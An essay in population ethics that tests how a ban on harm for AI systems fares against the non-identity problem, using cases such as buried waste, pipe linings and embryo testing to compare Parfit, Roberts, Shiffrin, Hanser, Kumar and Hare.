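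Counting the people an act makes worse off can also mislead when the same people will exist whatever is done. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) invent an example with three options for a group of tuberculosis patients: no treatment, strong antibiotics and weak antibiotics. Strong antibiotics make at least as many patients better off as worse off compared with no treatment, and so do weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave between two thirds and five sixths of patients worse off than no treatment would. A doctor who made each switch because it seemed to do no more harm than good would end up with a treatment that is worse for most patients than doing nothing.

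### How many future people the ban covers

The conclusion that a narrow ban covers "almost no one" beyond the people already conceived depends on how quickly an act changes who is born. Suppose the world continues to have 132 million births a year, or 132 billion over 1,000 years. If the share of births that an act leaves unchanged halves every year, the number of future people it leaves unchanged is

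132 million ÷ ln 2 ≈ 190 million.

That is fewer people than are born in a year and a half. If the share of births left unchanged instead falls steadily to zero over 150 years, the ban covers half of all births in that period, or 9.9 billion people.

| How the change spreads | Future people covered | Share of births over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| The unchanged share halves every year | 190 million | 0.14% |
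| Changed births start at a million a year and double every year | 740 million | 0.56% |
| Changed births start at a million a year and double every ten years | 7.4 billion | 5.6% |
| The unchanged share falls evenly to zero over 150 years | 9.9 billion | 7.5% |
| One changed birth spreads by descent alone | About 125 billion | About 95% |

The last row is unrealistic for a powerful AI, which would change a great many births at once and also affect people outside its victims' families. But it shows how much the argument relies on contact between people. If only descent mattered, a ban on harm would protect most of the people born in the next thousand years.

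Even 9.9 billion people is more than the world's present population, so "almost no one" is an odd description of them. They are a small share of the total only because the total covers 1,000 years. Over the first century, about two thirds of births are unchanged under the even decline, compared with only 1.4 per cent under yearly halving. The speed of the spread therefore matters most for harms that arrive within the next few generations. If a harm strikes after two centuries, the ban covers at most a few per cent of the people then alive in every row except the last.

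A strict ban can also protect people it doesn't cover. If buried waste would make 10,000 people ill and only one of them would have existed anyway, burying it harms that person, so a strict ban forbids the burial. The other 9,999 escape the illness too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher David Heyd makes a related point about someone who leaves broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child. Even if leaving it there can't be worse for their own child, it can be worse for a neighbour's. A moderate ban, which weighs harms against benefits, offers less of this protection, because harm to one covered person adds little to the case against burial.

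### Lives worse than nothing

Whether the designer left the baseline blank or entered zero made no difference for Omar, but it matters for someone whose life is so bad that it scores below zero. Suppose a chemical causes a boy to be born who would not otherwise have existed. He has a disease that keeps him in constant pain until he dies at three, and his life scores −20. The chemical harms him, and the ban covers him, if never existing counts as zero, but not if the baseline is blank.

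Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to compare a life with never existing. Heyd, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, thinks it doesn't, so bringing someone into existence can't harm them, however terrible their life. David Boonin, who like Heyd accepts most of the conclusions that trouble Parfit, is at least neutral on whether the comparison makes sense, and he restricts his view to lives no worse than no life at all.

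If non-existence counted as zero, the ban would rule out some of the worst things an AI could do, such as creating billions of people who live in agony. But the protection is weak, because it depends on whether a person's life as a whole is worse than non-existence. Suppose a woman owes her existence to an AI's release of a chemical, is happy until she is 40, and then spends five years dying painfully from that chemical. Her last years may be worse than nothing while her life as a whole is well worth living, as Parfit observed of the people who suffer most in the nuclear catastrophe. The ban therefore does not cover her. It would also permit a plan that gave everyone born in the 23rd century a life scoring 1, provided they would not otherwise have existed.

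### A poison released now and a poison released in 2150

A comparative ban would still limit what an AI could do to people in the 22nd century. The ban applies again each time the AI acts, and everyone alive at that moment is a necessary person relative to the new act.

Suppose an AI releases a slow poison into the groundwater today. It reaches a town's wells in 2150 and makes 10,000 people ill. A second AI puts a fast poison into the same town's reservoir in 2150 and makes 10,000 people ill within a week. Even if the second AI has run the world's transport for a century, so that everyone in the town owes their existence to it, a comparative ban on harm still protects them, because the same people would have stayed healthy if it had left the reservoir alone.

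Whether the ban covers the slow poison depends on how quickly the release changes who is born. If the share of births it leaves unchanged halves every year, practically none of the 10,000 victims would have existed without the release, so the ban permits it. If that share falls evenly over 150 years and the victims' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80, about 44 per cent of them would have existed anyway, so the ban forbids the release.

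The ban does not cover harms that an agent sets in motion well before the victims are conceived. It still covers almost all the harm from pollution that makes people ill within a few years, whether it is released now or in 2150. When the illness takes longer to appear, the ban still protects victims who were alive at the time of the release, but not children born later who fall ill at the same time as their parents.

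The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case of Kavka's that looks like a counterexample to the comparative test. A couple sign a contract to conceive a child and, for $50,000, hand it over at birth to a rich man as a slave. The child has a hard life that is still worth living, and without the contract the couple would have had a different child. Signing the contract and conceiving the child are therefore not worse for the child. But handing the child over is a separate act, to which the ban on harm applies anew. By then the child exists and would be better off if the couple broke the contract, so the ban forbids the handover. Depletion involves no such later act if the community uses up the resource before the people who will miss it are conceived.

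This makes the timing of an act strangely important. If an AI installed a valve today that opened automatically in 2150 and released the fast poison, its act would be the installation, which the ban might permit. If the AI instead had to open the valve itself in 2150, the ban would forbid it. A company that wanted to get around the ban would have a reason to automate its future pollution now.

A designer could close part of this gap by requiring the AI to disable any dangerous device it has installed, for as long as it can. Leaving the valve alone in 2149 would then break the rule, and the rule would protect everyone alive at the time. But this requirement goes beyond a ban on doing harm, because the AI must also prevent harm. It also would not help with the slow poison, which nobody can collect once it has spread through the groundwater.

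### Accepting that nobody is harmed

Some philosophers, including Schwartz, think the comparative test gives the right answer in these cases. Boonin accepts that choosing Depletion is not morally wrong, as long as the people who live with the results have lives worth living. On his view, the ban on harm covers every complaint anyone has in such a case.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Heyd puts decisions to create people in a separate "genethical" category, where they are neither wrong nor permissible. It is hard to see how a designer could build this category into a prohibition, since an AI considering whether to bury waste must either bury it or not. An AI that follows only the prohibition would treat a genethical act as allowed.

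Heyd also seems at times to go further than the comparative test requires. He suggests that future people have no moral status if we can still decide not to create them, even if we could have given the same people better lives. Suppose an AI running a fertility clinic can either treat a frozen embryo for a disease before transferring it or transfer it untreated. The same child would be born either way. If treatment is the baseline, transferring the embryo untreated harms the child. On this reading of Heyd, it does not harm the child, because the AI could also have left the embryo in the freezer.

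Most people who think about Depletion find it hard to believe that nothing is wrong with it. Boonin thinks this is because we are used to cases in which a low quality of life means that somebody has been made worse off. We find it hard to keep in mind that Depletion is different, so we react as if it had ordinary victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that philosophers who have understood the distinction since Parfit's work still consider Depletion wrong.

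Parfit's own reaction supports the reply. He had worried about future generations before he noticed the non-identity problem, and noticing it did not lessen his concern. He called his position the *No-Difference View*, which holds that a lower quality of life in the future is just as bad if it is worse for nobody in particular. He took the same view of his two medical programmes, and said he knew more people who agreed with him about them than disagreed.

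This evidence is informal and comes from people who had mostly thought hard about the problem. Boonin could say that the habit he describes still influenced them. But if the habit were the whole explanation, the objection to Depletion should weaken as people come to understand the case, and Parfit reported no such change in himself or in many of the people he knew.

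## Whether uncertainty about who will exist restores the protection

Mira is born in the same town and year as Omar. The waste that the AI buried a century earlier has made her even sicker than him, and her life scores 40. A comparative ban doesn't protect her, because she would almost certainly never have existed if the AI had buried the waste elsewhere. Melinda Roberts argues in *The Non-identity Fallacy* (2007) that this reasoning misuses the probabilities. If she is right, the burial harms Mira even if harming people means making things worse for them.

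### The same small chance either way

Before the AI chooses a site, Mira's chance of ever existing is tiny wherever the waste goes. As far as the AI can tell, burying the waste near the town doesn't improve that chance. Roberts argues that it is therefore a mistake to take her low chance of existing into account only when considering the other site.

Suppose Mira's chance of existing is one in a trillion with either site. If she exists, her life scores 40 with the waste near the town and 80 with it elsewhere. Roberts counts never existing as zero, so Mira's expected welfare is her score multiplied by her chance of existing:

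near the town: 40 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 40 trillionths

elsewhere: 80 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 80 trillionths.

The other site gives her twice the expected welfare, whatever her exact chance of existing, as long as that chance is about the same for both sites. The site near the town would have to make her at least twice as likely to exist to offer her as much.

Roberts compares this to a lottery. Someone steals money from the jackpot just before the winning number is drawn, and the theft takes 20.73 seconds. The timing affects which number comes up, and William wins the reduced prize. Without the theft, somebody else would almost certainly have won. But judged beforehand, William's chance of winning was equally small with or without the theft, and Roberts concludes that the theft harmed him.

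She says the same of Kavka's couple, who could have pretended to sign the slavery contract and then gone to the same hotel to conceive a child. As far as anyone could tell beforehand, pretending would have given the child they actually had the same tiny chance of existing as signing did, but as a free person.

### What Mira can say afterwards

At thirty, Mira knows that she exists. If the AI had chosen the other site, she would almost certainly never have been born. On this comparison, the burial gave her a life scoring 40, while the other site would have given her an expected score of 80 trillionths.

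Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The AI can use Roberts's calculation to work out which site offers Mira better prospects, given what it knows before it acts. Mira's own calculation measures the difference the choice made to her. The comparative account, as the narrow prohibition uses it, depends on that difference.

One objection to Roberts is that Mira can be better off with the other site only if she would exist whichever site is chosen. If her chances of existing with each site are independent, the chance of this is one in a trillion trillion. Nearly all the difference in expected welfare therefore comes from futures in which she would exist with one site but not the other. The other site would give her a better life if she existed, but she almost certainly would not exist.

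William's complaint is stronger than Mira's because he already existed and held a ticket when the thief took the money. The theft immediately made his ticket worth less, and an ordinary comparative ban covers that loss. If the thief still has the money after the draw, keeping it also leaves William worse off than returning it would. Mira held no ticket when the AI buried the waste, and nobody can now give her the life she would have had without the waste.

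Roberts could reply that what could have happened to Mira matters, not only what would have happened. Roberts (2019), in *Why Wear Blinders?*, imagines a doctor who saves a patient with medicine A but leaves them in poor health, when medicine B would have cured them fully. The doctor says that if he hadn't used medicine A, he would have walked out and let the patient die. Even if this is true, it is a poor defence, because he could have used medicine B.

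She makes the same point about a man called Warren, who has put a single sperm next to a single egg in a dish. Just before fertilisation, he adds a chemical that will impair the resulting child, Percy. If Warren hadn't added it, he would have thrown the sperm and egg away. But he could have left out the chemical and let fertilisation go ahead. A ban that uses this option as its baseline protects Percy, even though Percy doesn't exist yet when Warren acts.

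These examples are good reasons not to let an agent choose its own baseline by saying what it would otherwise have done. They don't help Mira much, because the doctor and Warren each know how to produce the better result for the same person, while the AI has no such method for Mira. Roberts (2016), in *Modal Ethics*, compares such cases to someone who must open a safe to disarm a bomb but doesn't know the combination. That person can open it in the sense that they might happen to turn the dial the right way, but nobody would blame them for failing.

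### How large the harm would be

Even if Roberts is right that the burial harms Mira, the harm may be too small to matter. In expected welfare, she loses 40 trillionths of a point. If the waste makes 10,000 people as ill as Mira, their combined loss is 400 billionths of a point. A strict ban would still forbid the burial, but a moderate ban would allow it for almost any benefit.

Roberts finds some support in American negligence law. In a Washington case from 1983, a late diagnosis of lung cancer reduced a patient's chance of survival from 39 to 25 per cent, and he died. He would probably have died anyway, but the court still allowed the claim. A concurring opinion treated the lost chance as an injury in itself, though a smaller one than the death. But that patient already existed when the doctors made their mistake, and his chance of survival fell by 14 percentage points. If a court measured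 Mira's injury the same way, it would award her practically nothing.

Roberts leaves open how to measure the size of the harm. She suggests that expected welfare could determine whether an act harms someone, and the difference between the two possible lives could determine how much. Mira would then lose 40 points, and the 10,000 victims would lose 400,000 in total. That figure seems more fitting for poisoning a town, but it gives full weight to a healthy life that Mira had a one-in-a-trillion chance of living.

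Adding up the small losses of everyone who might have existed gives the same total. If each possible resident has a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing and 10,000 are born, there are 10,000 trillion possible residents. Each loses 40 trillionths of a point, which makes 400,000 points altogether. Roberts can't use this sum, though, because she holds that people who never exist suffer no morally relevant harm, and they account for nearly all of the total.

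### Whether the effect on identity is too slight to count

Jörg Tremmel, in a 2018 chapter on climate ethics, also argues that the non-identity problem has little practical importance. Countless events help determine whether a particular person is born, and any one policy is only a small part of the cause. Tremmel concludes that we may ignore a policy's effect on who exists.

But a small cause can be enough to change who is born, just as one wrong digit in a telephone number is enough to reach a stranger. The comparative test depends on whether Mira would have existed without the burial, not on how much the burial contributed to her existence. Everything that happened before the AI chose a site is the same with either site, so it can't explain why she exists with one and not the other. Later accidents also affect who is born, but they are very unlikely to restore the same people.

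Tremmel's point is more persuasive as a claim about responsibility. It seems odd for a company to say that it gave Mira her life when all it did was bury waste near her grandparents. A designer who agreed could tell the AI to ignore its effects on who is born, which would protect Mira just as it would Omar. But this instruction would change the comparative test, which does not protect her as it stands.

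### Which cases the argument covers

Roberts's argument applies when the harmful option doesn't noticeably improve a particular person's chance of existing. Depletion and the Risky Policy are clear examples, as are Kavka's slave contract and his pleasure pill, which gives a parent brief enjoyment but damages the child conceived afterwards. The pleasure pill, as Roberts puts it, "isn't a fertility drug". A man who takes an aspirin instead could conceive the same child at the same moment, though he almost certainly won't.

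The argument would fail if the man couldn't conceive any child without the pill. Taking it would then greatly increase the child's chance of existing, and Roberts thinks it would no longer be clear that he did anything wrong. In her more realistic example, IVF makes a couple more likely to conceive but occasionally causes a birth defect. If IVF offers a possible child the best chance of existing and the child's life is still worth living, using it doesn't harm that child on Roberts's account, even if the defect occurs.

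The argument also doesn't help a child who couldn't have existed without the problem. In an example Roberts takes from Boonin, a woman called Wilma has a condition that will make any child she conceives now blind. If she takes pills for two months first, she will have a different child who can see. Waiting gives the blind child no realistic chance of existing with sight. Parfit's fourteen-year-old mother and most "wrongful life" lawsuits are similar. Roberts doesn't find it obvious that Wilma does anything wrong by conceiving now, so she doesn't regard the gap as serious. Anyone who shares Parfit's view of his two medical programmes will disagree.

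Choices that change the number of births cause another difficulty. Suppose one policy leads to 10 billion people scoring 50 each, and another leads to 9 billion different people scoring 55 each. If every possible person is equally likely to be among those born, the larger population gives each of them a better chance of existing. Their expected welfare is then proportional to the total:

10 billion × 50 = 500 billion

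9 billion × 55 = 495 billion.

On Roberts's test, choosing the smaller population seems to harm everyone born into it, even though they are better off than anyone would have been in the larger one. The test would rank policies by their total welfare, which Roberts wanted to avoid. A designer could instead compare only how well people fare if they exist, but then the test would no longer measure Mira's prospects, which include her chance of never being born.

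### If there is no fact about who would have been born

There may be no particular set of people who would have been born if the AI had chosen the other site, although the discussion so far has assumed there is. Roberts says of the lottery that no particular person "would have won" if the thief had left the money alone. The winner would depend on exactly how she refrained and how long she took. "Burying the waste elsewhere" similarly covers many possible acts, with lorries leaving at different seconds, and each could lead to different births. If conception is also partly a matter of chance, even an exact description of the alternative wouldn't settle who would have been born.

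Philosophers face the same problem with a coin that nobody tosses. Some think it is false that the coin would have landed heads if tossed, because it might have landed tails. Others think the claim is neither true nor false. On both views, the claim isn't true. Likewise, it isn't true that Mira would have existed and been healthier if the AI had buried the waste elsewhere, so on the comparative account, the AI still hasn't harmed her.

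This view weakens the claim that Mira owes her existence to the burial. Perhaps we can say only that she might not have existed without it. A designer could use this uncertainty by requiring the AI to show that nobody affected would have been better off if it had acted differently. The AI could never show this for the people of a distant century, so the rule would prohibit nearly everything it might do.

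Chance also affects people who already exist. Lena would very probably have stayed healthy with the old water treatment, but an infection could have damaged her kidneys anyway. If "would have been better off" requires certainty, the ban no longer protects even Lena. The designer therefore has to accept a very high probability, perhaps 99.9 per cent, as enough. But the probability that Mira would never have existed is 99.9999999999 per cent. A standard loose enough to protect Lena also lets the AI say that Mira would never have been born.

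### An agent that can predict births

Roberts's calculation gives Mira the same chance with either site because the AI can't tell which site will lead to her birth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most recent form of the argument uses only information the agent has just before choosing. An agent that could predict births would have different information, so Mira could lose her protection.

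| What the AI can do | Mira's expected welfare, waste near the town | Mira's expected welfare, waste elsewhere | Does the burial near the town harm her, on Roberts's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't predict births | 40 trillionths | 80 trillionths | Yes |
| It knows who will be born with each site | 40 | 0 | No |
| It can also make sure that Mira is born with either site | 40 | 80 | Yes |

The last row comes from a possibility Roberts considers in her notes on the lottery. A thief who uses a stopwatch to make the theft last exactly 20.73 seconds could instead spend that time not stealing. William would then benefit from the timing either way. Roberts adds that a real thief couldn't anticipate all the other details that affect the draw. But an AI that could predict and reproduce every relevant detail could give Mira a healthy life, so burying the waste near her town would harm her. An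 AI that could predict births but not control them would not violate the prohibition by burying it there.

The AI is very unlikely to be able to predict every birth in later generations. Based on Shiller's estimate of the number of possible sets of newborns in a year, a list of who will be born that year would take up less than a gigabyte, but to compile it the AI would have to predict which of some 200 million sperm reaches each egg. It would also have to predict when each couple will have sex, which can depend on the weather that night. If Lorenz was right that small errors overwhelm any weather forecast within about two weeks, better instruments wouldn't solve this. And if chance affects conception at a fundamental level, no amount of information would be enough.

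However, Mira's protection can disappear long before the AI can predict which sperm will fertilise an egg. Suppose it forecasts that two workers have a 90 per cent chance of marrying if the waste site opens near the town, and a 10 per cent chance if it opens elsewhere. It cannot tell which children they would have, but each possible child of theirs is nine times as likely to exist if the site is near the town. With the scores used for Mira, the nearby site gives each child four and a half times as much expected welfare, so Roberts's test no longer counts the burial as harming them.

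An AI that ran a region's housing, jobs and dating services might be able to make some forecasts of this kind. They would be less useful for a couple who will stay together whichever site is chosen, since their possible children would have roughly equal chances of being born. They would also become less reliable with each generation, because the AI would have to forecast marriages between people who don't exist yet. Prediction is much easier in a fertility clinic, where an AI that chooses which frozen embryo to transfer can identify which child may result without having to forecast anyone's behavior.

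A designer could try to preserve the protection by limiting the information used to judge the AI's choices. Roberts leaves open whether to judge an agent by what a reasonable person would know, by what an ideal person would know or by some more objective standard. Under a reasonable-person standard, the AI would have to ignore its forecasts of who will be born. But it should still use everything it knows about chemistry when it treats Lena's water, so the designer would need an exception for forecasts about identity. With that exception, the AI would treat Mira as equally likely to exist with either site, even if it knew that only the site near the town would lead to her birth.

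## Definitions of harm that cover people who owe their existence to the act

Roberts kept the comparative idea of harm and changed how it deals with chance. Other philosophers have redefined harm or replaced it with another concept, such as the violation of a right. Two cases from the year 2300 show whom each proposal would protect.

In the first case, an AI system chooses a cheap lining for the world's water pipes. The lining is safe for more than 250 years, but by 2300 it has begun to break down, and the water gives millions of people a painful joint disease. One of them is Nadia, whose life scores 50 and is well worth living. If the system had chosen a safer lining, none of the people alive in 2300 would have been born. The same number of other people would have lived instead, without the disease, and their lives would have scored 80.

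In the second case, an AI system that runs fertility clinics stops testing embryos for a gene that causes the same disease, to save money. Tomas inherits the gene generations later and has been in pain since birth. His life also scores 50. Nadia would have stayed healthy if someone had replaced the pipes when she was a baby, but nobody could have removed the gene from Tomas.

A comparative ban protects neither of them, since neither would have existed if the AI had chosen differently.

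### Harm without comparison

On a *non-comparative account of harm*, an act harms a person if it causes them to be in a bad state, even if they had no better alternative. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin gave the best-known argument for this account in 1999. In her example, someone drops gold bars on an island as gifts, and one of them hits an islander on the head. The gold leaves him much better off overall, but the donor has still harmed him.

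This shows that an act can harm people and leave them better off overall. It doesn't quite show that harm involves no comparison, because the islander's head would have been uninjured without the gift. Hanser (2009), in *Harming and Procreating*, suggests that a comparative account could allow for such cases by asking whether the person would have been better off *in some respect*. Nadia would not have been better off in any respect if she had never existed, so the revised account still doesn't cover her. Shiffrin's account does, because it counts pain, disability, broken limbs and death as harms in themselves. She thinks they all involve a serious conflict between people's will and their experience or circumstances.

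Elizabeth Harman reaches a similar result with a slightly different definition. On her view, an act harms someone if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity. These states are bad compared with the condition of a healthy member of the species, whether or not this particular person could ever have been healthy. Both accounts therefore cover Tomas as well as Nadia.

The AI might admit the harm and argue that the good in Nadia's life outweighs her illness. Shiffrin replies that only some benefits can justify harming people without their consent. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to save his life, because this prevents a greater harm, but not to win him a lottery prize, even one that would more than make up for the injury. Being born is more like winning the lottery, since nobody suffers from not existing. Shiffrin concludes that people who cause harm to provide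 such benefits owe compensation, but not that they must never cause it. Her view could therefore allow an AI to use the cheap lining if its developer sets up a fund for the people the lining will make ill.

Harman also replies that the same number of people will enjoy the benefit of existing whichever lining the AI chooses. These benefits cancel out, and the disease remains as a reason against the cheap lining. Hanser objects with a case in which a rescuer can save only one of two people, and can save the second only by breaking her arm. The benefits cancel out here too, but the rescuer may still choose the second person. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, makes the same objection with a doctor who can operate on only one of two patients, one of whom would have a painful recovery.

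Shiffrin's distinction explains why the rescue is different, because both people face death and the broken arm prevents something worse. So Harman's argument seems to need Shiffrin's. It also works best when the two options lead to equal numbers of people. If the cheap lining led to a larger population, the benefits would no longer cancel out. Harman accepts this, but thinks the reason against harming is still strong enough to rule out the harmful option.

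The strongest objection to both accounts is that they imply parents harm every child they conceive, because everyone feels pain at some point and dies, and neither would happen to someone who was never conceived. The city's new timetable would also harm every baby born because of it, so a ban using either definition might forbid almost everything an AI could do. Shiffrin seems reluctant to conclude that having children is always wrong.

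A threshold would avoid that conclusion. Eduardo Rivera-López proposes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that creating a person harms them only if their quality of life falls below some normal level. Ordinary parents would then harm few of their children. But if the threshold is a score of 40, the ban no longer covers Nadia, whose life is good apart from the disease. And if "normal" means normal at the time, an AI that made everyone in 2300 ill would lower the standard for judging its own policy. Harman's standard of a healthy human body avoids this last problem but not the one about parents.

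### Tracing the harm step by step

Hanser thinks that causing someone to be in a bad state isn't enough to harm them. He imagines a doctor who operates on a very short-sighted patient and improves her vision from 20/250 to 20/200. (Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from an object to see it as clearly as most people do from 200 feet.) The operation caused the bad state she is now in, since her vision would otherwise have been even worse, but the doctor has obviously not harmed her.

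For Hanser, harm depends on whether the act helps explain why someone is in a bad state *rather than a better one*. The explanation can have several steps. Nadia is ill rather than healthy because the lining in her pipes broke down. She already existed by then, so she would have been well if it had stayed intact. The pipes have this lining rather than a safer one because the AI chose it. Its choice therefore helps explain why she is ill, even though she would not have existed if it had chosen differently.

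Tomas is ill because he grew from an egg or sperm that carried the gene, and the AI didn't put the gene there. Its decision to stop testing embryos helps explain why Tomas exists, but not why he is ill rather than healthy. On Hanser's account, the AI therefore harms Nadia but not Tomas. The account also removes the objection about parents, because conceiving a child doesn't explain why that child has an inherited disease rather than being healthy.

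According to Hanser, Heyd accused him of treating the choice of policy in Parfit's Risky Policy and the later release of radiation as one event under two descriptions. Hanser answers that they are two events, three hundred years apart. That seems right, but a critic can still question whether the steps in the explanation can be joined. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks. He is alive because he ducked, and he ducked because the boulder rolled. If we join the two steps, we could say that the push helps explain why the hiker is alive, and so whoever pushed the boulder benefited him.

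Hanser would need a reason to join the steps for Nadia but not for the hiker. One possible reason is that ducking only removed a danger that the boulder had created, whereas the lining created a danger and then made Nadia ill. If this difference justifies treating the two cases differently, Hanser's account gives a designer much of what the comparative ban lacks. It covers pollution, radiation and slow poisons, even when they take centuries to reach anyone, without restricting parents.

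### Rights

James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can also wrong people by violating their rights, even if it doesn't make them worse off. In an example he took from Adams, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it still violated his right not to suffer racial discrimination. Similarly, Kavka's couple violate their child's right not to be a slave, even though the child would not have existed without the contract.

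If Nadia has a right not to have others poison her water, the AI violates it. Tomas is a harder case because nobody has done anything to his body. *Wrongful Life* (Archard, 2004) offers an argument that would cover him. On this argument, someone violates a child's right by denying her the enjoyment of what she has a right to, or by knowingly and avoidably putting her in a situation where she can't enjoy it. Someone who knowingly brings her into such a life puts her in that situation. If people have a right to reasonable health, anyone who conceives a child like Tomas, knowing about the gene, violates that child's right, and so would an AI that deliberately arranged the conception.

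With this broader kind of right, Archard's argument seems to imply that a couple who are slaves and cannot escape do wrong if they have a child, knowing it will be a slave too. Most people would find that harsh. A narrower right not to be *enslaved by someone* avoids the problem, since the couple's owner violates it and the couple do not. But this right protects Nadia and not Tomas, just as Hanser's account does.

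Parfit objected that the people affected might waive their rights. He imagined that his own mother had conceived him knowing he would have a short but worthwhile life. If someone told him that she had made one of his rights impossible to fulfil, he wrote, "I would waive this right." The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this with a surgeon who opens an unconscious patient's chest to save his life. We assume the patient would consent, so we don't accuse the surgeon of violating his rights.

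David Velleman replies that a child does not give up a birthright by being glad to have been born. Smith's case supports him. When Smith hears about the crash, he will be very glad that he wasn't on the plane, but he can still complain about the agent. The surgeon also differs from the AI, because the surgeon acts for the patient's sake and the AI chose the cheap lining to save money. Parfit could speak only for himself, and if the lining makes a million people ill, a strict ban forbids it unless all of them would waive the right.

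Parfit could answer that respecting Nadia's right would not have benefited her, because she would never have existed. Whether this matters depends on what rights are for. If they exist only to serve their holders' interests, a right that could never have benefited Nadia seems pointless. If they also limit how others may treat people, as Smith's case suggests, she can have a complaint even though she had no better alternative. But Smith had some standing before the agent insulted him, while Nadia did not exist when the AI chose the lining.

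A related proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Hallie Liberto, is to test whether the agent has exploited the person. Kavka's couple profit from their child's slavery, so they exploit the child unfairly, and the child's gladness to be alive does not excuse them. The enslaved couple do not profit in this way. But if people in 2300 are much richer and live much longer than we do, despite the disease, it is less clear that we have treated them unfairly compared with ourselves. If the AI had picked the lining out of carelessness and nobody had profited, there would be no exploitation.

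### Rights before birth

It also seems odd to say that the AI violated one of Nadia's rights in the 2020s, when she did not exist and had no rights. One answer is that the AI broke an obligation then, but the violation of her right happens in 2300. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, objects that this makes the wrong depend on luck. Suppose we do nothing about climate change for the sake of some trivial benefit, and people a century from now solve the problem. Those who live in two thousand years will escape the consequences, but Floris thinks we have still wronged them.

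He concludes that future people have rights now as "expected persons", meaning persons who are sufficiently likely to exist. He compares them to the dead. We can respect someone's wishes because they were hers, even though she no longer exists, so he thinks a person can have a claim on us without existing now.

Floris argues that the rights of expected people are weaker than those of people alive today. In his view, being an expected person matters only because being a person matters, just as an opportunity to educate children is valuable only because educating them is. He holds that the source of a value is worth more than what derives from it. The inequality is temporary, since the people of 2300 will be our full equals once they exist.

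A weaker right can still outweigh a stronger one if more is at stake. The AI may not give Nadia's generation a painful disease to make water bills slightly lower today. But when the interests are equally important, people alive now take priority. If the money saved on pipes would cure an equally painful disease in the same number of living people, Floris's view favours the cheap lining.

The timing of an act would then matter again, though less than under the comparative ban. An AI that poisons a town in 2300 violates the full rights of the people living there, while one that sets up the same poisoning today violates only their weaker rights. Floris also leaves open whether expected personhood comes in degrees. If it does, the rights of people in 3300 could be weaker still, because it is less certain that anyone will be alive then.

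The phrase "sufficiently likely to exist" also raises a problem about identity. Before the AI chooses the lining, Nadia's chance of existing is as tiny as Mira's was, although it is likely that some people will live in 2300. Nadia therefore counts as an expected person only as one of those people, not as Nadia in particular. Floris does not offer a full solution to the non-identity problem, and here he relies on Rahul Kumar, who argues that people can have claims under a general description.

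### Unjustified risk

Kumar starts from T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, on which an act wrongs people if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. To decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we consider what it would mean for people in various positions, such as drivers and pedestrians. We only need to know what people in those positions usually have reason to want, such as safety from injury, not who they are.

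Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, applies this to risk. A driver speeds past a parent who is teaching a child to ride a bicycle. Nobody is hurt, but the driver has wronged them both by endangering them without good reason. Kumar argues that a community that adopts Parfit's Risky Policy likewise wrongs the people of the distant future, whether or not the waste ever leaks.

Kumar thinks the AI put Nadia at risk, even though the safer lining would not have given her a healthy life. On this view, a person's risk depends on the group they belong to and on what anyone can know about it, not on every detail that makes them who they are. For example, you estimate a man's chance of going bald before fifty by looking at how many men like him go bald by that age. Similarly, the cheap lining creates a risk for "people living in 2300", and Nadia is one of those people.

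Kumar gives a similar answer about parents who learn that they should take a drug for six months before conceiving, to avoid a serious risk of birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child. He says they put that child at risk and were lucky, although a child conceived six months later would presumably have been a different person. His view could therefore cover Tomas, if dropping the embryo test was an unjustified risk to people in Tomas's position.

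But Nadia can be put at risk and still have no objection to the policy, since she has a good life because of it. Kumar answers this by leaving any interest in existing out of the description of people's positions. People in 2300 have reasons to want healthy joints, and those reasons count against the cheap lining. The fact that a particular person would not otherwise exist does not count in its favour. Someone who takes the non-identity problem seriously will question this step. Kumar assumes it here and refers readers to Elizabeth Finneron-Burns for the argument.

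Kumar also answers the objection about waiving rights. He grants that Nadia can't wholly regret the AI's choice, because she doesn't regret her own existence. But she can still blame the people responsible for the choice. When they chose, they knew only that somebody would have to live with the effects, and they showed too little concern for whoever that would be. She blames them for their attitude to people in general, rather than to her in particular.

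David Boonin, who accepts that depletion wrongs nobody, requires any solution to the non-identity problem to be modest, meaning that it must not be less plausible than the conclusion it is meant to avoid. Kumar thinks his own view meets this requirement because it uses the same account of risk for future people as for pedestrians. That reply is fair about risk, but the comparison is less exact for victims. Each pedestrian the driver endangers would have been safer if the driver had slowed down, and the general word "pedestrian" leaves out nothing important about them. The description "people living in 2300" omits the fact that these people owe their existence to the depletion, which is what creates the non-identity problem.

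Kumar's proposal is therefore more persuasive as a guide for an AI deciding what to do than as an explanation of what the AI did to Nadia. An AI choosing a lining knows only that people will be drinking the water. Kumar accepts the odd result that if humanity dies out before 2300, choosing the cheap lining was still wrong even though it wronged nobody.

### Comparing people by description

Caspar Hare defines a kind of harm that he calls *de dicto* (roughly, "according to the description"). An act harms "the people living in 2300" in this sense if whoever lives then is worse off than whoever would have lived then otherwise. The description can refer to different people in each case, just as a school that replaces its head teacher can truthfully say that its head is ten years younger than last year, although nobody has become younger. The people living in 2300 score 50 with the cheap lining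 and 80 with the safer one, so choosing the cheap lining harms them *de dicto*.

Wolf also compares people by the place they fill, and argued that two people who fill the same place could count as the same person in a moral sense. Hare's definition doesn't require that. Under it, Nadia and the person who would have lived in her place are different people, and we compare them because they fit the same description.

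The proposal fits many ordinary responsibilities. A woman who plans to have children may want "my first child" to be healthy long before any particular child exists. Someone who designs a playground wants it to be safe for the children who will use it, whoever they turn out to be. It is natural to ask for the same concern from an AI that designs water pipes.

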